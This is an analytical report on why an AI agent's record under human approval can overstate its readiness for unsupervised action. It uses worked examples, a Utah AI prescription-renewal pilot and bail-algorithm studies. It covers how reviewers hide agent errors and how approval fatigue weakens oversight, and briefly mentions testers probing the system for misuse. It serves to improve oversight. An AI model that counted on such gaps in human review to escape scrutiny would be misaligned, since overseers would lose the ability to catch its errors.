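# Why AI agent performance under human approval overstates readiness for unsupervised action

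## How agents are promoted, and three ways approval hides their errors

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions in the world, such as sending a message, issuing a refund or changing code. Most new agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. The model works out a series of steps and carries them out through tools, such as a connection to a customer database or a payment system. A chatbot's text does nothing until a person uses it, but an agent can "take actions without requiring human intervention", according to the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026).

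Many organisations start an agent in an approval stage, where it proposes actions of a given class and a person accepts or refuses each one before it takes effect. If the record looks good after some weeks or months, the organisation may let the agent carry out that class of action without asking. This report calls that decision promotion. But the record reflects the combined work of the agent and the people around it, and promotion removes some of those people. The agent's standalone performance, meaning how well it does when its own output is final, can be far worse than the record, though it is occasionally better.

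### From drafting to acting alone

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working approval stage on a platform where scientists run large computations with the help of coding agents. Before an agent makes a consequential change, it shows the user the proposed action and asks for approval. It can read logs and edit files inside the user's own project folders without asking. Writing anywhere else in the home directory always needs approval, because such a write could alter the agent's own permissions. Submitting a computation also always needs approval, even if the user has switched off confirmation of routine commands. The platform's highest level of autonomy is "autopilot", where the agent acts without confirmation, but the developers have not yet moved any class of action to that level.

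Firms usually place the checkpoints according to the damage an error could do. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests approval for irreversible actions such as payments and deletions, and for odd behaviour such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. It advises short, readable requests, which the person can accept, reject or, in complicated cases, edit. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes looser systems, some that let the agent act and review the result afterwards, and others that let it run until a risk signal halts it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tells customers to sort actions into those the agent takes alone, those it takes while notifying an operator, and those that need approval, so one agent can be at several stages at once.

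*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from the AI benchmarking group MLCommons, divides the whole promotion path into five tiers. In the first, a research tool drafts a summary of an earnings call and an analyst publishes it under her own name. In the second, a relationship manager asks for a draft email, edits it and sends it himself. The third is the approval stage itself, where a loan agent pulls credit records, verifies income and fills in the application, but pauses for approval before each write to the bank's systems. In the fourth, a trade-surveillance agent closes low-scoring alerts by itself and escalates any that involve a restricted security or an unknown pattern. In the fifth, a card-fraud system approves or declines payments within milliseconds, following preset rules.

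The tiers also differ in who takes over when the agent cannot continue. In the approval stage, a person is always present. In the next tier, a person steps in when the agent asks. In the top tier, the software must bring itself to a safe state, and a person finds out afterwards. Promotion therefore removes the person who would take over when the agent fails, as well as the person who makes the decisions.

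### The evidence for promotion

Official advice is to base an agent's autonomy on its track record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to use data on demonstrated performance when deciding whether to relax approval requirements. ASD (2026) likewise recommends starting with well-defined, lower-risk uses and expanding from there.

Firms often have little performance data beyond the supervised record itself. During 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed practitioners with 86 deployed systems and interviewed 20 teams for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Among those who answered the relevant questions, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied on people to check its output. Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with known answers)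 and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring of the live system and comparisons between versions.

In such a setting, the case for promotion tends to rest on the approval rate (the share of reviewed proposals that people accept), the edit rate (the share they change), complaints, and logged incidents. Gloat's *Governed autonomy*, guidance from a seller of workforce software, treats approval of 95% or more without modification as a signal that an action could move up a level. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that software could learn from the user's choices when to ask for approval, so that someone who always approves web searches need not be asked again. A practitioner's post at tianpan.co (2026) recommends further criteria, including an error rate below 0.5% on actions that write data.

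Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, found that another practitioner's article with the 95% cutoff reports no measurement to support it. Her more basic objection is that a series of approvals by one person measures "the reviewer-system pair as much as the system itself". She describes a reviewer who corrects the time window or the customer filter in every database query and then approves it. The approval rate is 100%, but the agent alone would make the same mistake every time. A firm that logs only the actions that went ahead overstates the agent's reliability further, because rejected proposals are not counted.

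A good result also doesn't show how much human help the agent needed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. One needed a human review rate of 39.2% to reach 76% reliability, while the other needed 29.6%.

### Filtering, routing and absorption

Human help gets into the record in three ways. An online shop whose agent handles refund requests can illustrate all of them.

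Filtering happens when a reviewer stops or corrects a bad action, so its consequences never appear in the record. For example, an agent proposes a £400 refund on a £40 order, and the reviewer corrects it to £40. The shop loses no money, nobody complains, and the incident log stays empty. A careful firm will have the rejection on file, but it observes real outcomes only for the actions a human let through. Statisticians call this problem selective labels.

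Routing means people or rules send hard or unusual cases elsewhere, so the agent never handles them. In the shop, a rule sends every dispute above £500 to senior staff. This changes the case mix, which is the proportions of easy, hard and unusual cases the agent receives. A score from an easy mix is a poor guide to performance on a harder one, however many cases it covers. Pan and colleagues found a similar arrangement, in which a second model scores the agent's responses and experts receive the low-confidence ones.

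Absorption also hides errors. Staff repair, explain or finish what the agent did, and nobody records that work against the agent. Suppose the agent sends the right refund to an expired card. A colleague in accounts notices, makes a bank transfer and closes the ticket, and the agent's statistics show another success. Jarmak therefore recommends keeping later reversals and incidents attached to the original action, since a failure discovered after the review window would otherwise count as a success.

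Some of these kinds of help are harder to reconstruct than others. A rejection usually leaves a log entry, but a repair may be traceable only through a colleague's timesheet or memory. A case that went straight to senior staff leaves nothing to find, because the agent never attempted it.

### One thousand requests

In this invented example, a firm receives 1,000 requests. Staff take the 200 hardest and the agent handles the other 800, getting 60 wrong. Reviewers stop 45 of those errors, so 15 bad actions go out. Staff quietly repair 10 of the 15, which leaves 5 failures for a manager to see.

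Reviewers approved 755 of this agent's 800 proposals, or 94%, and visible failures came to 0.6%. Those results depended on layers of help, and the agent looks less ready as each layer is removed.

| Human help still counted in the result | Failures | Requests | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing, filtering and absorption | 5 | 800 | 0.6% |
| Routing and filtering | 15 | 800 | 1.9% |
| Routing only | 60 | 800 | 7.5% |
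| None | 120 | 1,000 | 12% |

The bottom row needs the further assumption that the agent would get 60 of the 200 hard requests wrong, which is 30%, compared with 7.5% on the easier ones. Weighted by the case mix, the overall rate is 0.8 × 7.5% + 0.2 × 30% = 12%, about nineteen times the rate the manager sees. The agent is the same in every row. The firm could work out the 7.5% with good logs and some digging, but it couldn't work out the 30% from anything in its files.

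Which row matters depends on which help the firm plans to withdraw. If it drops approval but still sends hard cases to staff, the relevant figure is 7.5%, which means 60 bad actions go out instead of 15. Customers would notice 20 of them if staff still fixed two in three, or 50 if staff had time for only ten repairs, as they do now. The 12% figure applies if the firm hands everything over to the agent.

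The approval rate can mislead because it rises when reviewers miss more errors. If the reviewers had missed five more, the rate would have reached 95%, enough for Gloat's signal. It would have been 100% if they had stopped reading altogether, and all 60 errors would have gone out. People who face a long run of prompts can stop reading them, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) discuss as approval fatigue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. But the rate would also have been 100% if the reviewers had corrected the 45 bad proposals and then approved them. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), which proposes promoting agents by correction rate, acknowledges the same ambiguity, since a low correction rate can come from a competent agent or from a reviewer who has stopped checking.

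Hsu and colleagues propose a partial solution. They would measure how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals, and would occasionally plant harmless but wrong proposals to see how many the reviewers catch. In the example, the catch rate is 45 out of 60, or 75%. A firm that knew this rate could divide its 45 rejections by 0.75 to get the total of 60 errors. The method works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones and every rejection was deserved. It also does not cover the 200 requests that went to staff.

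*The Stochastic Gap* (2026) tested an agent on purchasing cases. At one setting, 42.3% of the cases stayed entirely within the range where the agent could act alone, but only 16.1% finished with no escalation and no mismatched action by the agent. A firm that counted every case needing no human as a success would have estimated a success rate more than twice the actual one.

### Untested behaviour, and reviewers who do harm

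Some skills the agent will need after promotion also go untested under supervision. One is escalation, the agent's own decision to stop and pass a case to a person. An agent that pauses before every important action never has to show that it can tell which cases are beyond it, so it can build a long and spotless approval record even if it would never ask for help when it should. In the tier just above approval, the human fallback depends on the agent recognizing those cases, and Hsu and colleagues locate the risk of that tier in the handoff.

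Approval also hides how far an error can spread, because the agent can work only as fast as a person reads its proposals. If it misreads a refund policy, it might make one or two bad proposals before the reviewer talks to whoever maintains it. Without review, it can apply the same misreading to hundreds of orders before anyone looks.

Human approval can also understate an agent's readiness. Human help usually improves results, and *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several studies in which agents did better with a person in the loop than alone. But *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that good reliance requires reviewers to accept correct output as well as override wrong output. People also fail to accept correct output. They reject sound proposals, and sometimes they make correct output worse, as happens with some medical imaging software.

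The example so far assumed that all 45 rejections were justified. Suppose instead that 30 of them blocked good actions and were never corrected. The approval rate would still be 94%, but the agent would have made 30 errors on its 800 requests instead of 60. The reviewers would have prevented 15 of those errors and added 30 of their own, so the supervised process would have got 45 requests wrong, compared with 30 for the agent alone.

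## Utah's AI prescription renewals: moving from doctor approval to automatic issue

Doctronic, a New York health-technology company, runs an AI system that renews prescriptions for patients in Utah. The pilot began with a doctor approving each renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The company and the state have agreed on a rule for ending this approval stage. Doctors would then check every renewal after the system had sent it, and eventually only a sample. The contract is public and the state has released results from the first five months, so outsiders can compare the rule with the evidence behind it.

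Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it waive particular rules temporarily to test AI products. State and federal law do not normally allow an AI program to handle prescriptions. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah officials waived those requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene. Deseret News (2026) reported that the pilot went live in December 2025. The state announced it on 6 January 2026.

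### From pill bottle to pharmacy

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the system to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new drug or change a dose. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although its heading calls it a draft. The list of permitted drugs has about 190 entries, mostly common long-term medicines for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances and injectables.

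A patient opens an account, proves her identity and photographs the label or the bottle. The system then queries Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a doctor. Otherwise it asks the patient what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It then applies clinical guidelines and either recommends the renewal or escalates the case. A good deal of routing therefore happens through the drug list and the initial checks before the system makes any recommendation.

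### Three phases, in several versions

Under the signed agreement, phase one covers the first 250 patients, and a doctor reviews every decision before the prescription goes out. In phase two, covering the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards. In phase three the company reviews 5–10% of renewals each month.

Some accounts describe the phases differently. In January, Medical Economics (2026) described the trial as letting an AI system approve some renewals without a physician's sign-off, but that is planned only for the later phases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company checks a 10% sample in phase two. This looks like a mix-up with phase three. In a letter from state officials, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026),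 clinicians review renewals soon after issue in phase two and check a random sample only in phase three.

Suppose phase two produces 1,000 renewals and ten of them are wrong. Doctors reviewing every renewal would see all ten, but a 10% sample would include one on average, and none about a third of the time.

The pilot used to leave phase one after 250 filled prescriptions in total, but each group of medicines now advances separately after 250 of its own, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This is an improvement, because under the old rule blood thinners could have advanced after 250 prescriptions for blood-pressure pills. But the signed agreement counted patients, which is a stricter measure. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many people return almost immediately for a second or third renewal, so 250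 prescriptions could come from far fewer than 250 people.

Once the count is reached, the office must still approve the move to automatic issue. The agreement names three measures for phase one but sets no pass mark for any of them. They are how often the AI approves a request, how often doctors agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy without a technical fault.

About seven months into the pilot, Fierce Healthcare reported that it was still in phase one and that the state had started an independent review of the data. In later answers, which also cover pilots approved in October 2026, the office did not report that phase two had started or give any findings from the review. It gave October 2026 as the end of Doctronic's first term and said any extension would be a separate decision.

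### The first five months

The state published its results in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. A second doctor then reviewed those cases. Overall, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare. Doctors judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

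Neither outlet gives the number of cases, though Fierce calls the sample small. Scaled to 1,000 requests, the percentages come out like this:

| AI's decision | Doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Escalate | Appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Overly cautious | 87 |

If the system had recommended renewal for all 1,000 requests, doctors would have agreed with about 742 of the recommendations, or 74%, assuming they would have renewed all the "overly cautious" cases. Escalating 280 requests raised agreement on the rest to 91%.

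That is still lower than the figure officials had quoted. They had said Doctronic's recommendations matched those of doctors in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). The number probably comes from a company study cited in Doctronic's proposal to the state, in which the AI's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. Renewing prescriptions is a different task with a different case mix.

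### What a doctor's agreement can show

The reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered, so none of these percentages measures patient outcomes. If a patient forgot to mention a hospital stay and the AI didn't ask, a doctor reading the same interview would probably miss it too.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that much may be missing from Surescripts data, which show what pharmacies dispensed. A full health record can also show failing kidneys, a recent pregnancy, or a discharge letter that stopped the drug. The memo considered requiring access to the full record but recommended only that Doctronic encourage it, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and a strict rule could exclude them.

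The patient's own doctor is best placed to catch such an error but may not know about the renewal. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that Doctronic leaves it to patients to inform their doctors, although the refill does appear in Surescripts. If the doctor later corrects the error by stopping the drug after a bad blood test, Doctronic may never find out, and it has to report only the harm it becomes aware of.

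Another problem with the 97% figure is that the second doctor saw only the cases the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the score but never lower it. Suppose the second doctor had read every case without knowing the first doctor's verdict, and was exactly as strict. He too would have questioned 9% of the recommendations. Both doctors questioned 3%, so the other 6% would be ones the first had passed, leaving only 85% approved by both. The same two doctors could therefore produce a score of 97% or 85%, depending on whether a renewal needs one approval or two.

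On those assumptions, the doctors would have agreed with each other 88% of the time. This fits the claim in *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That counts in the system's favour, because some of the 9% is ordinary disagreement among doctors. But doctors can also agree on a mistake when they work from the same incomplete record.

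The reviewers were Doctronic's own, and the company has an interest in a high agreement rate, though that doesn't mean the reviewers were lenient. Doctronic also assessed how serious the disagreements were, using a published scale, and rated the reported cases between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status note from about three months in. The independent review would help here, particularly if its doctors can see the patients' full records.

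The patients also chose to take part, and the office acknowledges in its memo that the resulting bias is unknown. People who can manage an identity check and a photo upload may be healthier or better organised than average. Others may have come because they had no doctor, or because their doctor wanted to see them before renewing. The mix of patients could change again when renewals become automatic. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, and a patient hoping to get round a refusal has more reason to try once no doctor reads the request first.

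### Retuning the system

Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because the doctors thought many of its escalations were unnecessary. But the state, in a data sheet quoted by TechTarget, welcomed overcaution in a new system.

Suppose the company relaxes the system so that it recommends 80 of the 280 requests it used to escalate. If it picks only requests that doctors thought didn't need escalating, the objection rate falls slightly, from 65 in 720 renewals (9%) to 65 in 800 (8%). If its choice is no better than random, about 55 of the 80 will be cases that doctors wanted to see, and the rate rises to 120 in 800 (15%). The result will presumably lie in between, but phase one cannot show where, because doctors reviewed those requests only as escalations, not as recommendations from the retuned system.

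Any escalation threshold involves a trade-off, and the company is right that needless escalation delays treatment. The problem is applying the old record to the new setting. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health-policy scholar whose commentary TechTarget cites, warns more generally that vendors may change a tool significantly after adoption without repeating the original scrutiny. A sensible rule would restart the phase-one count for any kind of case the system newly approves.

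### The rule of three

Even a perfect run of 250 cases proves less than it seems to. Suppose harm occurs independently in each case with probability p. The chance of seeing no harm in n cases is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. Under this "rule of three", if no harm occurs in n cases, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

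If 250 cases pass without harm, the upper limit on the harm rate is 1.2%. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would harm 120 patients. The limit falls to 0.3% after 1,000 cases without harm and to 0.1% after 3,000. If the 250 are patients, as in the signed agreement, and each makes one request, only about 180 of them would receive a recommendation to renew, and the limit is nearer 1.7%. Several renewals by the same person are not independent, so they lower the limit less than the formula suggests.

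Under the new rule of 250 cases per group, the upper limit on a group's harm rate is 1.2% if none of its patients is harmed. That limit may be tolerable for antihistamines, but it is hard to defend for blood thinners, where an error can cause a serious bleed. A threshold based on potential harm would require far more cases from the riskier groups.

The calculation also assumes that someone would notice the harm and that future cases will resemble those already counted. Most importantly, the limit in phase one applies to the AI and the doctor together. About three months in, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. That is reassuring about the AI working with a doctor, but even 3,000 harmless renewals would not establish the same limit for the AI alone if doctors reviewed them first.

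### Reviewing after the prescription has gone out

When a doctor holds back a renewal in phase one, statisticians can at best put bounds on what would have happened if it had been issued. In phase two, doctors would no longer screen renewals before they take effect, so the record could include the consequences of renewals that a doctor would have held back.

At phase-one rates, 1,000 patients making one request each would receive 720 renewals straight away. A doctor would have questioned about 65 of these beforehand, and two doctors would have questioned about 22. Those cases are the most informative in the pilot. The doctors' caution was mostly unnecessary if nearly all of these patients do well, but if several end up in hospital, the approval stage was preventing harm that could not appear in its record.

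Patients bear the risk of errors that are caught only after a renewal is issued. By the time a reviewer objects, a patient may have collected 90 days of pills, and the reviewer has to reach her before they harm her. The agreement protects the doctor whose name is on the renewal from state licensing action for relying on the AI in that role. Patients keep their right to sue, but in a May memo the office found that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed malpractice liability and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed striking the disclaimer and lifting the cap for the pilot's renewals. It now tells the public that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

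Reviewing after the action is reasonable when errors are reversible and the reviewer is quick. But it produces outcome data only if someone collects them, and the agreement's plan for phase two is mostly to keep reviewing records. Doctors would assess the interview and the decision as before, and the company would also count how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor. Systematic reviews of clinical outcomes would start only in phase three, once a year. To learn what happened to the 65 patients, someone would have to contact them after some weeks or check their hospital records.

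Some human help would remain in phase two. Each renewal carries a label identifying it as AI-generated, and a pharmacist can pass it to a Doctronic doctor. A reviewer who phones a patient on the second day also prevents any harm that would have occurred on the sixtieth. The phase-two record would be much closer to standalone performance than the phase-one record, but it would still include the effects of these interventions.

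### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot immediately. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also argued that renewing a prescription is a medical decision, in which a doctor adjusts the dose, looks for side effects and new interactions, and checks that the drug still works. Without that review, the board wrote, patients could stay on outdated or suboptimal treatment for months or years.

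The state refused the next day. Officials replied that medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch, that the AI covers most of the points the board listed, and that the office could cancel the agreement at any time. Their main reason for continuing was that a doctor reviewed every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". Pavelle likewise told Axios that doctors oversaw every prescription in the first phase and would remain involved afterward.

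This is a strong defence of phase one, but it does little for phase two, because the safety it describes comes from the doctor, whom phase two removes. The officials also invited the board to look at how often the AI and the doctors agreed, which is the measure least able to reveal an error that both make.

The state makes a better argument in its May memo, which compares the AI with ordinary practice. Covering doctors often work through queues of renewal requests with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states can issue emergency refills from dispensing records alone. Missed medication also does harm, and the memo cites an estimate of about 125,000 American deaths a year. An AI that made some mistakes could still be better than the present system. But nobody has measured the rate of harm in either, and the state accepts in the memo that a patient's history matters most in long-term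 illness, which is all the pilot covers.

The doctors' criticism changed the pilot. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular drugs on the list, the office removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, an ingredient in some headache medicines. The memo also proposed asking patients on blood thinners about bleeding and, at later stages, requiring current lab values on file before release. Flecainide had passed the clinical review before launch, but people who knew the drug saw the problem when they read the list, without needing an agreement rate.

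The office and the board have since formed a joint working group. Utah has continued to approve pilots, adding three in October 2026 that include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that these could eventually let AI provide care plans and medications without human review. Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that outside evaluators would take part.

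Utah's published rules are stricter for pilots that start new treatment than for Doctronic's. In the first stage, two independent doctors must approve every prescription. To advance, a pilot needs at least 95% agreement between doctors and the AI over hundreds of cases, with no missed "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that should block the case automatically. A severe adverse event returns the system to full human review. The office's summary does not specify how to score a case when the two doctors disagree. On Doctronic's figures, the system would pass with 97% if one doctor's approval were enough, but fail with roughly 85% if it needed both.

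## Bail decisions: judging an algorithm when a human decided the cases

When a doctor in Utah refuses to renew a prescription, nobody finds out what the pills would have done to the patient. Court records have the same gap. Statisticians have studied it closely in bail hearings and worked out how much we can learn from such records about an algorithm that has never decided a case.

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge has to predict what the defendant would do if released, mainly whether he would miss a court date or commit another crime. The court finds out only if he is released, so its records contain these outcomes only for people whom a judge was willing to release. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty, using the machine-learning term "label"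 for a known outcome. Medical researchers knew it decades earlier as verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of heart diagnosis. They could misjudge a test's accuracy if they knew the true diagnosis only for patients who had been sent for a definitive examination.

Outcomes are missing only for the cases that the human refused. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes facing this problem as a student, when he advised a small-loans company on automating its decisions. If the algorithm would have refused a loan that an officer had granted, he could check whether the borrower repaid, but if it would have granted a loan that an officer had refused, there was no repayment record to check. Removing human approval from an AI agent raises the second, harder question, because the agent would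 have taken every action that the human rejected.

Testing the algorithm only on released defendants doesn't solve the problem. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model on New York City arrests. Given one released defendant who missed court and one who didn't, it rated the first as riskier about 71% of the time. But that figure doesn't show whether the model would improve on the judges. If they already jailed exactly the riskiest defendants, even a very accurate model would add nothing, and if they jailed people at random, a weak one would help. Judges also see things the files leave out, such as a defendant's manner in court, so they may have jailed the riskier of two people with identical files.

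### Starting from the most lenient judge

Lakkaraju and colleagues address part of the problem with a method called contraction, which relies on some judges releasing more people than others. In an invented example, two judges each hear 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss court.

The method starts with the lenient judge's 90 releases because their outcomes are all known. The algorithm ranks the 90 by predicted risk, and the researcher removes the riskiest ten, as if they had been jailed. That leaves 80 releases, the same number as the strict judge made. If seven of the ten had missed court, 11 failures remain, or 11% of all defendants, compared with 14% for the strict judge. Removing ten people at random would have left about 16 failures. The strict judge therefore did better than chance at choosing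 whom else to jail, and the algorithm did better than the strict judge.

The calculation uses only outcomes that actually happened, so nobody has to guess what a jailed person would have done. However, the 11% reflects the decisions of both the algorithm and the lenient judge. The ten people that judge jailed stay in jail throughout the calculation, although the algorithm might have released some of them. The method also cannot test any release rate above 90%.

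The comparison also depends on three conditions. The judges must hear similar cases, as they would if the court assigned cases at random, and they must differ in leniency. The lenient judge must also not be unusually good at assessing risk from information missing from the files. Otherwise, the 90 defendants that judge released would be safer than their files suggest, and the comparison would attribute the judge's skill to the algorithm. The judges do not have to agree about which defendants are risky.

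Kleinberg and colleagues applied this reasoning to New York, where 758,027 defendants faced a release decision between 2008 and 2013. Within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, which judge heard a case depended largely on who was working. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. If the extra detentions had followed the algorithm's ranking, missed court dates would have fallen by 20.1%.

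In a broader simulation, the algorithm made every release decision and cut failures by 24.7% without jailing more people. But it released some people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate their outcomes from those of released defendants with similar files. This assumes that judges' unrecorded impressions carried little information. The results were qualitatively similar under fairly extreme alternatives to that assumption, but the 20.1% figure is still more reliable because it doesn't depend on estimated outcomes.

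### The Dane County trial

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave a less favourable result for a different algorithm. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases in which the judge chose between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail. The algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and nine facts about criminal history to rate the risk of missing court, of a new crime and of a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation.

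Each case had an even chance of reaching the judge with or without the score. The same judge decided both kinds of case, and the researchers could compute the recommendation for all of them. Arrestees didn't know whether the judge had seen a score, so it could affect their later behaviour only through the bail decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 preprint gives the counts:

| Judge's decision | Score recommends signature bond | Score recommends cash bail |
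|---|---|---|
| Without the score: signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 195 (20.7%) |
| Without the score: cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 149 (15.8%) |
| With the score: signature bond | 543 (57.3%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| With the score: cash bail | 70 (7.4%) | 173 (18.2%) |

Seeing the score raised the judge's agreement with it from about 70% to 76%. It did not make the decisions significantly more accurate.

The researchers could measure the change in accuracy despite the missing outcomes. Because they assigned the score at random, both groups should contain the same proportion of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond. If the judge with the score gives signature bonds to three more such people in every hundred, three fewer must face needless cash bail. The researchers can therefore calculate the difference in needless bail decisions between the groups without knowing the number in either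 group.

No trial group had its cases decided by the score alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for its error rates. Even so, relying on the score alone would clearly have led to needless cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did. For non-white arrestees, the score's overall error rate was also significantly higher than the judge's. The difference in misses, where a person released on a signature bond commits a new crime, was generally not significant. Llama 3, an open language model given the same information as the score, was also harsher than the judge, both overall and in every subgroup. Because that model is now old and was given only a short list of facts, the result is weak evidence of what current models could do with a full case file.

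The Dane County results are interim, covering about 40% of the enrolled cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. They don't contradict the New York results. Kleinberg and colleagues built a model from hundreds of thousands of local records and compared it with judges at equal release rates, which tests how well the model ranks people. The Dane County score came with its own threshold. In cases the judge decided without the score, the algorithm recommended cash bail for 36% of arrestees, while the judge imposed it on 25%. Some of the algorithm's extra false alarms may come from that threshold rather than from poor ranking. But an organisation that lets an algorithm decide has to use it at a particular threshold, so the Dane County comparison is closer to the one it needs.

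### What the missing outcomes could change

The width of the range follows from comparing the judge and the score case by case. Let a miss cost 1 and a false alarm, here needless cash bail, cost l. The classification risk of a decision-maker is the share of cases that are misses plus l times the share that are false alarms. There are four combinations of decisions:

| Judge | Score | Outcome on a signature bond | Score's cost minus judge's cost |
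|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | Known | 0 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | Unknown | 0 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | Known | l if no new crime, −1 if a new crime |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | Unknown | −l if no new crime, +1 if a new crime |

When the judge and the score agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so the difference between them is zero even if nobody knows which. When the judge was more lenient than the score, the record shows which was right. It doesn't show this for the cases in the bottom row, where the judge was stricter. Some of those defendants paid bail and were released, but their behavior with money at stake doesn't show what they would have done without it.

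Let q be the share of cases in the bottom row. If everyone in it would have committed a new crime, the row adds q to the score's cost relative to the judge's. If nobody would have, it subtracts l × q. The distance between these extremes is

q − (−l × q) = (1 + l) × q

So the data can only narrow the difference in risk to a range of width (1 + l) × Pr(judge blocks, algorithm would allow). D'Amour derives this expression for a single group of cases, without using their recorded characteristics. In Dane County, the probability in this expression, q, was 9.4% for the judge without the score. If false alarms and misses count equally, l is 1 and the width is 2 × 9.4 = 18.8 percentage points. A larger sample would not shrink the range, because the extra cases would be missing the same kind of outcomes.

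The third row determines where the range lies. Suppose, as an invented figure, that 60 of the 195 people whom the judge treated more leniently than the score committed a new crime. The judge was then wrong in 60 cases and the score in 135, so the score made 75 more errors out of 943 cases, or 8.0 points. Adding and subtracting 9.4 points gives a range from 1.4 points better than the judge to 17.4 points worse. The score looks worse, but the missing outcomes could still make it better than the judge.

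The comparison also depends on l. If l is 1.78, meaning that needless bail counts as 1.78 times as bad as a miss, the range in this example widens and shifts, so the score is worse by about 2 points even in its best case. In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found the judge preferable once l reached 1.78 and the overall result ambiguous at lower values. They tried values from 0.01 to 100 and never found the score preferable.

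Combining the trial's two groups narrows the range. The score recommended a signature bond for about 64% of arrestees, and random assignment means this 64% should contain the same mix of people in both groups. Suppose that without the score, the judge gave signature bonds to 54 of those 64 points, of which 14 committed a new crime and 40 did not. With the score, the judge gave them to 57 points, of which 13 committed a new crime and 44 did not. The group with the score leaves 7 points unknown on its own. But the group without the score shows that at least 14 points in both groups would commit a new crime if given a signature bond, and the group with the score shows that at least 44 would not. Together they account for 58 of the 64 points, leaving 6 unknown. With l at 1, the width of the range falls from 14 points to 12.

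Adding 57 and 54 would be a mistake, because the two groups largely reveal the same kinds of people. D'Amour points out that the combined range is still narrower than the range from comparing the algorithm with the most lenient decision-maker alone. Researchers can narrow it further by calculating it separately for different kinds of case.

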